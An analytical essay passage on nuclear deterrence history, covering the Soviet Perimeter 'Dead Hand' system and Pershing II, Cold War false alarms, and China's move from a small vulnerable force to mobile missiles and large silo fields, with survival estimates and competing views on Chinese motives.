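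Perimeter was a way to deliver the launch order if cables and ordinary radio failed. A command post would launch a rocket carrying a powerful transmitter in place of a warhead. As the rocket flew over the country, it would signal surviving missiles to fire from their silos without any action by their crews. According to the technical website Missilery.info, the planned flight path peaked at about 4,000 km. From that height, a transmitter has a line of sight to places nearly 5,800 km away in every direction, enough to cover most of the Soviet Union.

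Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, sets out the steps, drawing largely on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who helped to build the system:

1. A senior official switches Perimeter on during a crisis.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they find any, the system checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff's war room. If it does, and no more signs of attack appear for a while (Thompson suggests 15 minutes to an hour), it shuts down.
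4. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker.

Soviet forces rehearsed the launch sequence on 13 November 1984. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the exercise from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The General Staff used a simulated war room in Leningrad to activate a radio station near Moscow. A signal from the station launched a command rocket from a test site near the Volga, and the rocket relayed the order to a heavy missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an ordinary test.

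### How automatic it was

People who worked on Soviet nuclear forces disagree about how much Perimeter left to its crew. In Blair's version, a few people had to be present for mechanical tasks, but the equipment would detect the explosions, form the launch order and send it. Yarynich stressed to Thompson that the people in the bunker could launch but did not have to. He said the high command had rejected several earlier designs that needed no human.

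*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) includes a 1995 study for the Pentagon in which witnesses disagree about whether the Soviet Union deployed an automatic trigger. General Andrian Danilevich said it explored automatic triggers but abandoned them as too dangerous and unreliable. Several other officials said the military had deployed one but would activate it only in a crisis.

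The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* draws on a book by Podvig to describe one of the rejected designs. Once someone activated the system, the command rockets would have launched unless they received an order to stop within a set time. Planners dropped the idea because they feared nobody could stop the process.

Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006), Podvig's website, quotes a 1985 memorandum by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party's department for military industry. Belyakov complained that officials had paid too little attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which leaders would activate in a crisis after telling the adversary about it. Perimeter was already in service by then, so his complaint is good evidence that it did not work that way.

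Podvig wrote in 2006 that Perimeter had no automatic response, but in 2026 he wrote that it had an automatic mode in the 1980s, which the military did not use. Both statements can be true if the equipment could launch missiles automatically but commanders kept a person in the chain. Podvig also doubts that the person makes much difference, since a wire could do the job of an officer deep inside a mountain who turns a key whenever a red light comes on. When Yarynich was asked what he would do alone in the bunker, he said he did not know.

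### The two timelines

The table sets Perimeter and a related command post in the Urals beside Pershing II.

| | Soviet command system | Pershing II |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | August: the government orders work on Perimeter | Early American work on a more accurate Pershing, with a planned range of about 740 km |
| 1975 | December: preliminary design of the command rocket finished. First proposals for the Urals command post, 1975–80 | Development under way |
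| 1979 | 26 December: first flight of the command rocket | 12 December: NATO decides to deploy a version with a much longer range |
| 1982 | January: construction starts in the Urals | July: first test flight |
| 1983 | Perimeter not yet in service | December: first missiles operational |
| 1984 | November: full exercise | Deployment continues |
| 1985 | January: Perimeter enters service | December: all 108 launchers in place |

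The exact dates for Perimeter come from Missilery.info, which draws on histories of the Soviet design bureaus. Other accounts support them. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* dates the start to 1974, relying on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*. Blair places the design in the 1970s. Thompson describes the system as in service in 1985, as does a column on Yarynich in West Hawaii Today (2012). The dates for the Urals command post come from a Russian military unit's own chronology, which Podvig translated.

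Pershing II cannot explain why the Soviet Union began Perimeter. The command rocket first flew two weeks after NATO's decision, and its designers had finished their preliminary work four years earlier. But the missile could have made Soviet leaders more willing to finish the system. During the flight tests, the government asked the designers to extend Perimeter from silos to submarines and bombers. Construction in the Urals also began after NATO had announced its plans.

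There is little sign that the military rushed Perimeter into service. Missilery.info says that flight tests ended in March 1982, almost three years before the system went on duty, and the *West Hawaii Today* column describes a troubled project that Yarynich had to fix. But the same Missilery.info page also says that the tests ended in 1986. If so, the military put Perimeter on duty before it had finished testing, which might mean that Pershing II had made deployment urgent.

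### What Pershing II could do

NATO planned to deploy 108 Pershing IIs, all in West Germany, and 464 slower cruise missiles in five countries. It was responding to the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that could reach any target in Western Europe. Each Pershing II carried one warhead. The United States said the missile had a range of about 1,800 km and could not reach Moscow, but Soviet officials said its range was 2,500 km.

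By the American figure for the Pershing II's range, Moscow was roughly 250 km out of reach from the missiles' home bases in southern West Germany. But the launchers were mobile, and Moscow is just under 1,800 km from the Hamburg area. A crew that drove north could in theory have threatened the city, though only at the limit of the missile's range and from a position not far from the East German border. A Soviet planner who doubted the American figure even slightly had to assume that Moscow was within range.

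Beudot repeats a common claim that Pershing II could have destroyed Moscow in six minutes. To cover 1,800 km in that time, it would have had to average 5 km a second. A ballistic missile with that range reaches only about 4 km a second and needs at least ten minutes. Six minutes would fit a target about 600 km away. Beudot also says the missile flew beneath Soviet radar, but cruise missiles do that, and Pershing II climbed several hundred kilometres. Thompson's figure of 10 to 15 minutes between radar detection and impact is more plausible, though still somewhat too long.

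Pershing II's accuracy was new. Its warhead compared a radar picture of the ground with a stored map and typically landed within about 30 metres of the target, while submarine-launched missiles of the time missed by several hundred metres. This accuracy put hardened command posts at risk, though perhaps not the deepest, since the United States had cancelled a version of the warhead designed to burrow into the ground before exploding.

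Pershing II could not have disarmed the Soviet Union. Beudot counts 1,398 Soviet intercontinental missile launchers in 1985, many of them far beyond Pershing II's range. Even if every Pershing II had destroyed one, almost 1,300 would have been left. The missile was much more useful for killing leaders and cutting communications at the start of a larger attack. Perimeter protected against that danger, so Pershing II made Perimeter more valuable than it had been when work on it began.

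### Older reasons for Perimeter

Missilery.info gives a different motive for the 1974 decision. In the early 1970s, Soviet officials worried that an enemy could jam the radio links between the high command and the missile forces. A rocket broadcasting from high above the country would be harder to jam or destroy than a transmitter on the ground. Blair puts more weight on the fear of a sudden attack that would paralyse the arsenal.

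American submarines in the Norwegian Sea could already hit Moscow about as quickly as Pershing II later could. A submarine armed with Poseidon, which entered service in 1971, carried 16 missiles with about ten warheads each, more warheads than the whole Pershing II force. Poseidon was not accurate enough to destroy a deep bunker, but it could have destroyed government buildings, radio masts and airfields around Moscow. Submarines therefore explain the Soviet fear of losing contact with the leadership better than Pershing II does, while more accurate missiles help to explain why the Soviet Union kept building deeper bunkers.

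Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about pre-emption. According to the interviews that Burr and Savranskaya published, in the 1960s Defence Minister Andrei Grechko and other commanders sought the means to pre-empt because they thought the Soviet Union could barely retaliate after a surprise attack. Political leaders later insisted on making retaliation possible, with harder silos, better warning and improved command systems, including command missiles. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019) says the choice to absorb an attack before retaliating was made during an internal struggle in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

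In 1972, two years before the government ordered work on Perimeter, Soviet leaders took part in an exercise that simulated an American attack killing 80 million Soviet citizens and destroying 85 per cent of the country's industry. A general who was there recalled that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, trembled when officers asked him to press a button, and wanted to be sure it was only an exercise. A command system that did not depend on one frightened or ailing man clearly had its appeal. Yarynich told Thompson that Perimeter removed "unique responsibility" from politicians and generals.

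On this evidence, Perimeter was part of a hedge that Soviet leaders chose over pre-emption. Much of the evidence comes from former officers remembering events decades later, and they had reason to make their plans sound defensive. But the 1974 start date supports their account, because it comes soon after the change in strategy and long before NATO's decision to deploy Pershing II.

### Mobile missiles and deep bunkers

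The Soviet Union also made its weapons harder to find. The SS-25, an intercontinental missile on a heavy truck, entered service in 1985, and the SS-24, which could launch from a railway car, followed in 1987. Work on the SS-25 had begun in 1977, so this precaution also predated NATO's decision. Carnegie Endowment (2015) treats the growing share of mobile missiles and the stronger submarine force as signs that Moscow wanted a guaranteed second strike.

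Most Soviet warheads nonetheless stayed in silos. Former officials told the Pentagon's interviewers that heavy silo missiles were cheaper and that Soviet geography made submarines hard to deploy. They also blamed the arms industry, which sold the armed forces more missiles than they had asked for and resisted cuts that would have eliminated jobs. As in the United States, fear of attack explains the more survivable forces better than it explains the size of the arsenal.

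The command post in the Urals lies under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain about 1,300 km from Moscow. Its designers wanted "absolute" protection, meaning it could survive a direct nuclear hit, and they looked for rock that radio signals could pass through so that they could bury the antennas too. Pershing II could not have come close to reaching the site, so distance alone would have protected the bunker from it. Designing the bunker to survive a direct hit makes more sense as a defence against American intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles.

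### Launch on warning and the false alarm of 1983

Launch on warning would have been a cheaper way to protect Soviet missiles, but a false alarm in 1983 showed its danger. On 26 September, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control centre south of Moscow, reported the warning as a false alarm because he reasoned that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the sensors.

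Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His job was to tell his superiors what the satellites had detected, and they would also have looked for confirmation from radar. In the popular version, which Hunt gives in *The Dead Hand*, a review of Hoffman's book, Petrov instead had ten minutes to decide whether to launch a counterattack and probably saved tens of millions of lives.

Podvig goes further, arguing, according to Romeo Squared (2021), that Soviet leaders had refused to make such a decision under so much time pressure and planned to respond only to a confirmed attack. If that is right, an alarm from Petrov might have led to a preliminary command, but no missiles would have launched unless nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Beudot, by contrast, says launch on warning was Soviet policy before Perimeter, and the interviews in Burr and Savranskaya also describe growing interest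 in it.

The Soviet Union probably had the ability to launch on warning but did not intend to rely on it. That made the false alarm less dangerous than popular accounts suggest, though leaders who had planned to wait might not have done so in a worse crisis. Podvig is more worried about automation in the warning system than in Perimeter, because a mistake there would come before any bomb had exploded. He repeats Yarynich's story that the missile forces' command centre once sent out a preliminary command in error. One missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognised the mistake.

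Perimeter may have reduced the pressure to launch on warning. In Thompson's account, leaders who received an unclear signal could switch the system on and wait. They could switch it off if the signal turned out to be a flock of geese, and the Soviet Union would still retaliate if the attack was real. Nobody is known to have used Perimeter this way in a crisis, and it was not yet in service on the night of Petrov's alarm.

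### Whether Moscow considered striking first

In 1968, long before Pershing II arrived, a Soviet Defence Ministry study found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In 1981 the General Staff concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic. According to the interviews in Burr and Savranskaya, pre-emption remained an option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980, the year after NATO decided to deploy Pershing II.

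Destroying Pershing II would have been much easier than disarming the United States, because the missiles had only three main bases, all within range of the SS-20. Soviet war plans surely covered those bases, but nobody has shown that Soviet leaders considered attacking them in peacetime. Such an attack would have started a war with NATO and left nearly all American nuclear weapons intact. The chance of retaliation, r in the earlier calculation for sabotage, would have been close to 1. Moscow had been more willing to threaten a nuclear rival in 1969, when it hinted at an attack on China's small nuclear programme.

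Soviet leaders nonetheless feared a first strike. In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a programme called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", to look for signs that the West was preparing one. Officers abroad had to report details such as lights on late in government buildings and unusual blood drives. The best-known evidence comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He said that many of his colleagues did not believe in the danger but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them.

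RYAN began more than two years before Pershing II was operational, but concern about the missile soon became part of it. In February 1983 the KGB warned its London office that Pershing II would need only four to six minutes to reach distant targets in the Soviet Union. The estimate was too low, but the warning shows that the missile was adding to Moscow's fear. President Reagan's plan for missile defence, announced the following month, also added to that fear, because Moscow saw the shield as support for an American first strike, according to Thompson.

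In November 1983, NATO rehearsed its procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet commanders put some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. A secret American review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles has since argued from Eastern bloc records that Soviet intelligence followed the exercise closely and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack.

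Even the more alarming reading describes possible pre-emption, not a Soviet plan to start a preventive war before Pershing II could reach the country's leaders. The timing also counts against Pershing II as the direct cause, because the exercise ended on 11 November and the first missiles reached West Germany later that month. The episode is better evidence that a frightened state can misread its rival in the months before a new weapon arrives.

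### Why keep it secret?

A deterrent works only on an enemy who knows about it, or at least suspects it. George Shultz, who was secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, told Thompson that he had never heard of Perimeter. The chief Soviet arms negotiator at the time had not heard of it either. The United States, by contrast, let Moscow know about Looking Glass, the command aircraft that could order a launch if an attack destroyed command centres on the ground.

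While Perimeter was secret, it could make retaliation much more likely without making a first strike any less tempting. Suppose American planners believed that an attack on Moscow had a 90 per cent chance of preventing retaliation. Under the earlier calculation for a first strike, with C = 5 and R = 100, they would expect a loss of 15. If Perimeter cut the real chance to 30 per cent, the expected loss would rise to 75, but planners who did not know about Perimeter would still put it at 15.

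Secrecy had some advantages for Moscow. Thompson reports that Soviet officials feared the United States would find a way to disable Perimeter if it knew how the system worked. He also reports that Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, said Perimeter was meant to restrain the Soviet side. Zheleznyakov said the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" by assuring them that revenge was certain whatever happened. A general who believed that could wait for proof of an attack. Perimeter could serve this purpose whether or not Washington knew about it.

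This explanation depends on the memories of two men, and it would be more convincing if a document from the 1970s supported it. Belyakov's memorandum shows that at least one senior official in 1985 wanted a system that would also frighten the enemy. Russia has since moved closer to his view. Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* recounts that the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

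### The treaty that removed the missiles

NATO's 1979 decision came with an offer to negotiate over intermediate-range missiles, and in 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give them up entirely. Soviet negotiators refused, and they walked out in November 1983 as the first Pershing IIs arrived. Talks resumed in 1985 under Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Reagan agreed in outline to remove these missiles from Europe, but the summit failed because Reagan would not accept limits on missile defence. In February 1987, Gorbachev dropped his demand that the two issues be settled together.

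Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km and let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy them. By 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Moscow gave up more than twice as many, but it got rid of Pershing II without having to attack it or find a defence against it.

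The bargain was possible because NATO wanted a Soviet weapon removed as badly as the Soviet Union wanted Pershing II removed, and because inspectors could count missiles and launchers and watch crews crush or burn them. The treaty still came eight years after NATO's decision and four years after the first Pershing II became operational, and until then the Soviet Union had to rely on its hedges.

The INF Treaty did not cover submarine-launched missiles. After American crews destroyed the last Pershing II in 1991, submarines could still hit Moscow about as quickly, and Perimeter stayed on duty. The original command rockets left service in 1995 under a separate arms treaty, but newer ones replaced them. According to Russian military publications cited by The Insider, the enlarged command post under Kosvinsky Kamen went on combat duty in 2023.

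## Why China moved to mobile missiles and then to silo fields

China had good reason to worry about losing its missiles, because in the early 1990s it reportedly had only four that could reach Washington. Soviet leaders had so many missiles that they worried less about losing them all than about losing the ability to give orders.

China left its nuclear force weak for three decades after its first nuclear test. It then put long-range missiles on trucks, and since 2020 it has built most of about 350 new silos, even though silos are the easiest launchers to find. Fear of a disarming strike explains part of this history, but not why China waited so long or chose silos.

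### Three decades with a vulnerable force

Chinese leaders built their early missiles with particular enemies in mind. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) describes a plan, approved in 1965, to build four types of missile in eight years. The shortest-range type could hit American bases in South Korea and Taiwan, and the longest, the DF-5 (Dong Feng, or "East Wind"), was meant for the continental United States. After border clashes in 1969, the Soviet Union became the main enemy, and Mao Zedong sought better relations with the United States. By the 1980s China could strike back at Soviet cities. Its leaders judged that sufficient and stopped producing material for bombs, even though China could barely threaten the United States, which was by then almost an ally.

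*China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (Fravel and Medeiros 2010) describes how exposed China's nuclear force was. China kept most of its missiles in caves, and crews had to roll them out, stand them up and fill them with liquid fuel before launching. Its DF-5s, which numbered about twenty by the later 1990s, were in fixed silos and took even longer to fuel. Chinese bombers had no shelters, and the country's only missile submarine never went on patrol before its refit in the mid-1990s. China also had no system to warn of incoming missiles.

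Fravel and Medeiros call the strategy behind this force assured retaliation, which means deterring an enemy with a small second-strike capability. Mao and his successor Deng Xiaoping believed in the idea but never said how many weapons had to survive or how much damage they had to do. Mao apparently thought a few would be enough. Zhang recounts that Mao told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany.

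China's armed forces did little to work out the details of nuclear strategy until the mid-1980s, when officers began developing a doctrine. Fravel and Medeiros blame the Cultural Revolution of 1966–76, which left the military short of expertise, and a political system in which nobody questioned Mao's or Deng's views on strategy. China had enough bomb material for a larger arsenal but did not build one, so poverty alone is unlikely to explain the small force. Limited money and engineering ability better explain the shortage of good missiles and submarines.

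The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang doubts that China's ability to retaliate was ever assured. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), he modelled a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American ones in 2000 and 2010, and found that China could not count on retaliating after any of them. He concluded that Chinese leaders set a very low standard for deterrence. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, he calls their approach "first strike uncertainty" because it relied on the enemy's doubt that an attack would destroy all of China's nuclear weapons. He admits that a little doubt may not be enough to deter an enemy, since the Soviet Union threatened China in 1969 despite it.

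How a government responds to vulnerability depends heavily on how much retaliation it thinks it needs. Chinese leaders thought they needed little, so for decades they neither attacked their rivals nor did much to guard against them. American planners treated far smaller gaps in their own defences as urgent.

### Missiles on trucks

China's first road-mobile intercontinental missile, the DF-31, appeared in 2006. It used solid fuel, so its crew did not have to fuel it before launching. Its range of 7,200 km was too short to reach the continental United States, but the DF-31A, which entered service a year later, can reach most of it.

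An attacker who knows where a missile truck is can destroy it much more easily than a silo. The truck's protection comes from moving after the attacker has last seen it. A truck travelling at 40 km an hour can cover 20 km in the half-hour that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Roads narrow the search, while tunnels and dummy trucks make it harder. A truck still in its garage lacks this protection. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers fear AI will also expose trucks that have dispersed.

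In *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), Cunningham and Fravel thought mobile missiles had brought China close to a dependable second-strike capability, just as American missile defences and long-range conventional weapons threatened to undermine it. They drew on interviews and more than sixty articles from a Chinese military journal, but could not interview planners from the missile forces. They predicted China would keep its strategy and add missiles and warheads to make retaliation more certain.

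China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, which made conventional attacks on its nuclear forces a problem. If conventionally armed American cruise missiles destroyed Chinese nuclear launchers, a strict reading of the promise would forbid a nuclear response. Cunningham and Fravel found that Chinese strategists deliberately left it unclear whether China would respond with nuclear weapons in this case, hoping to discourage such an attack without building a much larger arsenal.

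China still officially promises no first use, and it has added missiles and warheads, as analysts predicted. But in 2015 those analysts described the expansion as modest, and it has since grown beyond that.

### The silo fields

In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite images found three large groups of missile silos under construction in China's northern deserts. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, all begun since March 2020. China is also building 30 silos for DF-5 missiles in mountains farther south and east. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based missiles and equal about three-quarters of the American force.

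The silos in the fields are about 3 km apart, far enough that an attacker would need at least one warhead for each. They are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, so an attacker would probably have to use nuclear weapons. That removes much of the ambiguity Cunningham and Fravel described, because a nuclear attack would clearly release China from its no-first-use promise.

The launcher numbers below come from *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, the table accompanying Kristensen and colleagues' survey. They include every silo in the three fields, whether or not it holds a missile.

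| Weapon | In service from | Launchers in 2026 | Warheads assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-5, in silos | 1981 | 23 | 71 |
| DF-31A and DF-31AG, on trucks | 2007 and 2018 | 104 | 104 |
| DF-41, on trucks | 2020 | 28 | 84 |
| DF-31B, in the three silo fields | 2023 | 320 | 150 |
| JL-3, on six submarines | 2022 | 72 | 72 |
| DF-26, a regional missile on trucks | 2016 | 300 | 100 |
| H-6N bombers | 2020 | 20 | 20 |

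Another 19 or so warheads for missiles not yet in service bring the total to about 620. Zhang estimates that China had about 290 in 2019.

Pentagon officials think China has loaded more than 100 of the 320 desert silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and saw no widespread loading, though crews could have loaded missiles when no satellite was overhead. Empty silos can still serve as decoys. If 100 silos held missiles, an attacker who knew which ones could aim two warheads at each and use 200. An attacker who didn't know would have to target all 320, using 640 warheads to destroy the same number of missiles.

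### What 300 silos add

A simple calculation shows how much protection numbers alone provide. If nine in ten attacking warheads work, and nine in ten of those land close enough to destroy a silo, each warhead has a 0.81 chance of destroying its target. That figure is an assumption, not a measurement of any American warhead. If the attacker aims two warheads at each silo, a silo survives only when both fail, which has a probability of 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.036.

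| | 20 silos | 300 silos |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads the attacker uses | 40 | 600 |
| Silos that survive, on average | 0.7 | 11 |
| Chance that the attack destroys every silo | 48% | 0.002% |
| Chance that no warhead gets through if defences stop 90% of those launched | 93% | 34% |

The attacker has an almost even chance of destroying every silo if there are 20, roughly China's position in the late 1990s, but practically no chance if there are 300. The last row assumes that each surviving silo launches one missile with one warhead. It helps explain why missile defence worries Chinese planners so much, since a system that could never stop 300 missiles might stop the eleven left after a first strike.

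The calculation also assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. If both warheads aimed at a silo came from the same missile and that missile failed, the silo would survive. With one missile in ten failing, about 33 of the 300 silos would survive instead of 11. An attacker can avoid this by targeting each silo with warheads from two different missiles.

Shared faults can also hurt the defender. Early in 2024, reports of an American intelligence assessment described corruption in China's missile forces and silo lids that did not open properly. In April and May of that year, Kristensen and colleagues saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, and they think the covers hid repairs to the lids. If the same fault had kept every lid shut, China could not have launched missiles from its silos, whether eleven survived an attack or all 300.

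### Why CSIS expects fewer survivors

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published a more pessimistic estimate after Israel destroyed many Iranian missile launchers in 2025. *Is the Hunt Back On?* adapts Wu's model to an American attack with submarine-launched warheads. It concludes that China should not expect any of its silos to survive today, and that no more than two or three silo missiles would survive in 2035, even if China filled the new fields with armed missiles.

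The number of armed silos accounts for much of the difference. If China had 100 armed missiles in silos, between three and four would survive under the assumptions used above. But China stores nearly all its warheads away from its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that only about 34 warheads were on missiles in January 2026, and some of those may have been at sea. A surviving missile without a warhead can't be used to retaliate until one is brought to it, so an estimate of zero for a surprise attack is reasonable.

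For 2035, CSIS's text describes fully loaded fields with warheads on the missiles, but according to a note under its chart, only half the missiles would have them. If half of the 350 missiles were armed, about six armed missiles would survive in the simple calculation, more than CSIS's two or three. CSIS must therefore assume a more effective attack, but it does not give the number of warheads per silo or their chance of success. Two warheads per silo, each with a 0.92 chance of success, would leave about two of the 350 missiles. So would three with a 0.81 chance each, but that attack would take 1,050 warheads.

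The United States has roughly 1,800 deployed warheads. CSIS assumes the United States would have to hold back half of them to deter Russia, which leaves about 900 for all targets in China, including mobile missiles, airfields and command posts. For that reason, CSIS thinks it would be dangerous for the United States to try to exploit China's weakness.

China's mobile missiles do better if China disperses them before an attack. CSIS estimates that in a crisis in the 2030s, at most 22 dispersed launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads would survive. A defence with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would let through three out of 30 on average, and would have only a 4 per cent chance of stopping them all.

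Kristensen and colleagues are more confident in the Chinese force. They argue that an attack would probably follow weeks of tension, giving China time to put warheads on missiles. They also say that because the launchers are in tunnels across large mountain ranges, even a large nuclear power could not prevent some retaliation. CSIS replies that the United States can strike or seal off deeply buried sites, but by its own figures China could still destroy several American cities if it had time to prepare. The two sides disagree most about a surprise attack in peacetime, which neither considers likely.

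### Submarines and early warning

China could hide missiles on submarines instead of keeping them in visible silos, but its missile submarines are noisy. It has six such submarines, and according to Kristensen and colleagues the original design was about a hundred times louder than the quietest Russian and American boats. In wartime China would probably keep them in protected waters close to home. From the Bohai Sea, east of Beijing, the JL-3 missile can reach only the north-western part of the continental United States, and from the South China Sea it cannot reach the continental United States at all. A quieter class, the Type 096, has been delayed.

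Early warning protects missiles differently, by letting China launch them before an attack arrives. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards launch on warning, which Chinese writers call "early warning counterstrike". By early 2025 China probably had five satellites for detecting missile launches, although CSIS counts three. In an exercise in November 2021, a missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would kill them in five minutes. Standard procedure was to evacuate, but their commander ordered an immediate launch.

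Kristensen and colleagues do not regard this as proof of a new policy, because China might want the option of launching quickly without planning to depend on it. Launch on warning would require China to keep warheads on its missiles in peacetime, since half an hour is too short to fetch them from storage. The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that controls the armed forces, has long been reluctant to hand over warheads, and recent purges of senior missile officers have probably made it more reluctant. Launching on a false alarm would also break China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

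### How fast the arsenal is growing

The Pentagon's latest report to Congress put China's stockpile in the "low 600s" at the end of 2024 and projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to Army Times' *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* (2025) estimated about 600 warheads, and the group raised its estimate to 620 a year later. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China added about 20 warheads in 2025, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. To get from 620 to 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add about 76 a year.

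The official and independent figures are not fully separate, so their agreement only partly confirms them. Kristensen and colleagues, who produce the federation's estimate, can match the Pentagon's number only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos, though they have seen little loading there. American forecasts of Chinese forces also have a poor record. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency predicted more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, and in 1999 it predicted more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's count for 2020 was in the low 200s.

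Earlier Pentagon reports projected that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035, but recent ones have not repeated the projection. Its absence from the 2025 edition may not mean much, because the Pentagon shortened that report to concentrate on new information (Korda 2026, *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*).

### The dispute over China's motives

Zhang thinks the build-up was mainly a response to American counterforce weapons and missile defences. In his account, Chinese leaders came to see the United States as their main adversary after 2011, but their existing force had been designed for Soviet targets and was nearly useless against the United States. They decided how large the new force would be during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16.

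The change of adversary helps explain the delay. China was more vulnerable to an American strike in 1995 than in 2015, so vulnerability alone would have produced a build-up much earlier. Washington added to Chinese suspicion by refusing to say whether it accepted that each country could devastate the other. Glaser and Fetter (2016) quote a Chinese complaint that if the United States could not answer such a simple question, something was seriously wrong with the relationship.

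CSIS points out that silos are an odd choice for a country worried about surviving a first strike. China may have built them because it could do so quickly while it worked on quieter submarines, and because attacking hundreds of silos would use up American warheads. CSIS suggests that a large missile force might temporarily make up for weaknesses that take longer to fix.

Prestige may also have played a part. Kristensen and colleagues list it among the likely motives, along with Xi's aim of making China a world-class military power. China displayed several new nuclear missiles at a parade in September 2025, but its government has barely acknowledged the silo fields, which would be odd if it had built them for prestige.

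*Raising the minimum*, published by Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, argues that China wants a secure second strike so that the United States cannot use its nuclear advantage to coerce it, especially over Taiwan. That would give Chinese leaders a reason to expand their arsenal even if they thought an American first strike very unlikely.

Some American officials and analysts suspect wider aims, such as nuclear parity, coercion of China's neighbours, or the ability to fight a limited nuclear war. Their best evidence is the DF-26, a regional missile whose launchers rose in number from 18 to about 300 after 2018. The Pentagon thinks it would suit a low-yield (less powerful) nuclear warhead, which a commander might use against a base or a fleet. Yet Kristensen and colleagues estimate that only about 100 of China's 620 warheads are for the DF-26,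 while about 480 are for intercontinental and submarine missiles. They also find no evidence that China will reach parity, since even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the American stockpile.

A force built for retaliation can also help an aggressor. If the United States could not disarm China, it might hesitate to defend Taiwan, whether or not Chinese leaders ordered the silos for that reason. We can't tell what they intended from the number of missiles. A large increase in low-yield regional warheads would strengthen the case that China has wider aims, while Zhang's argument would be stronger if China stopped construction in return for limits on American missile defence.

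On present evidence, the best explanation for China's expansion of its long-range force is that it feared losing its ability to retaliate after a first strike. Its change of adversary best explains the timing. The number of silos is harder to explain. Wu estimated in a 2019 talk that the United States was highly unlikely to reduce China's deterrent below its 2010 level, which Chinese leaders had been willing to accept. By 2015, they either wanted more certainty that the deterrent would survive or had other reasons to expand the force.

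### No prospect of disarming the United States

Attacking the United States was never a serious solution to this problem. In the late 1990s China had about twenty missiles that could reach the American mainland, while the United States had hundreds of silo missiles and a fleet of submarines. Even now, aiming two warheads at each of the about 400 American silo missiles would take 800 warheads, more than China's entire stockpile. The submarines at sea would survive and could then destroy China.

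China could have attacked something smaller, such as the interceptors in Alaska or the radars that guide them. Such a strike would have weakened American missile defences for a while, but it would have left every American nuclear weapon intact and given the United States a strong reason to use some of them. Waiting was safer and more likely to improve China's position. Chinese leaders had little reason to think that time favoured the United States, because China's economy was growing much faster than the American one for most of this period and provided more money for missiles each year.

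### The American response

Hedging has nevertheless had a drawback for China beyond the price of the silos, because it has given the United States a reason to consider expanding its own arsenal. In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress urged the United States to prepare for two nuclear rivals of similar strength, and to plan for putting stored warheads back on its missiles. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon was exploring options for a nuclear build-up. No treaty now prevents such a build-up, since New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026.

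Missile defence could hurt China more than extra warheads would. American governments used to say that their defences were meant for small attacks by countries such as North Korea, not for Chinese missiles. President Trump's Golden Dome is supposed to stop attacks by major powers too. CSIS notes that supporters of better defences want to stop attacks as large as thirty warheads, which is about how many China might have left after a first strike in the 2030s.

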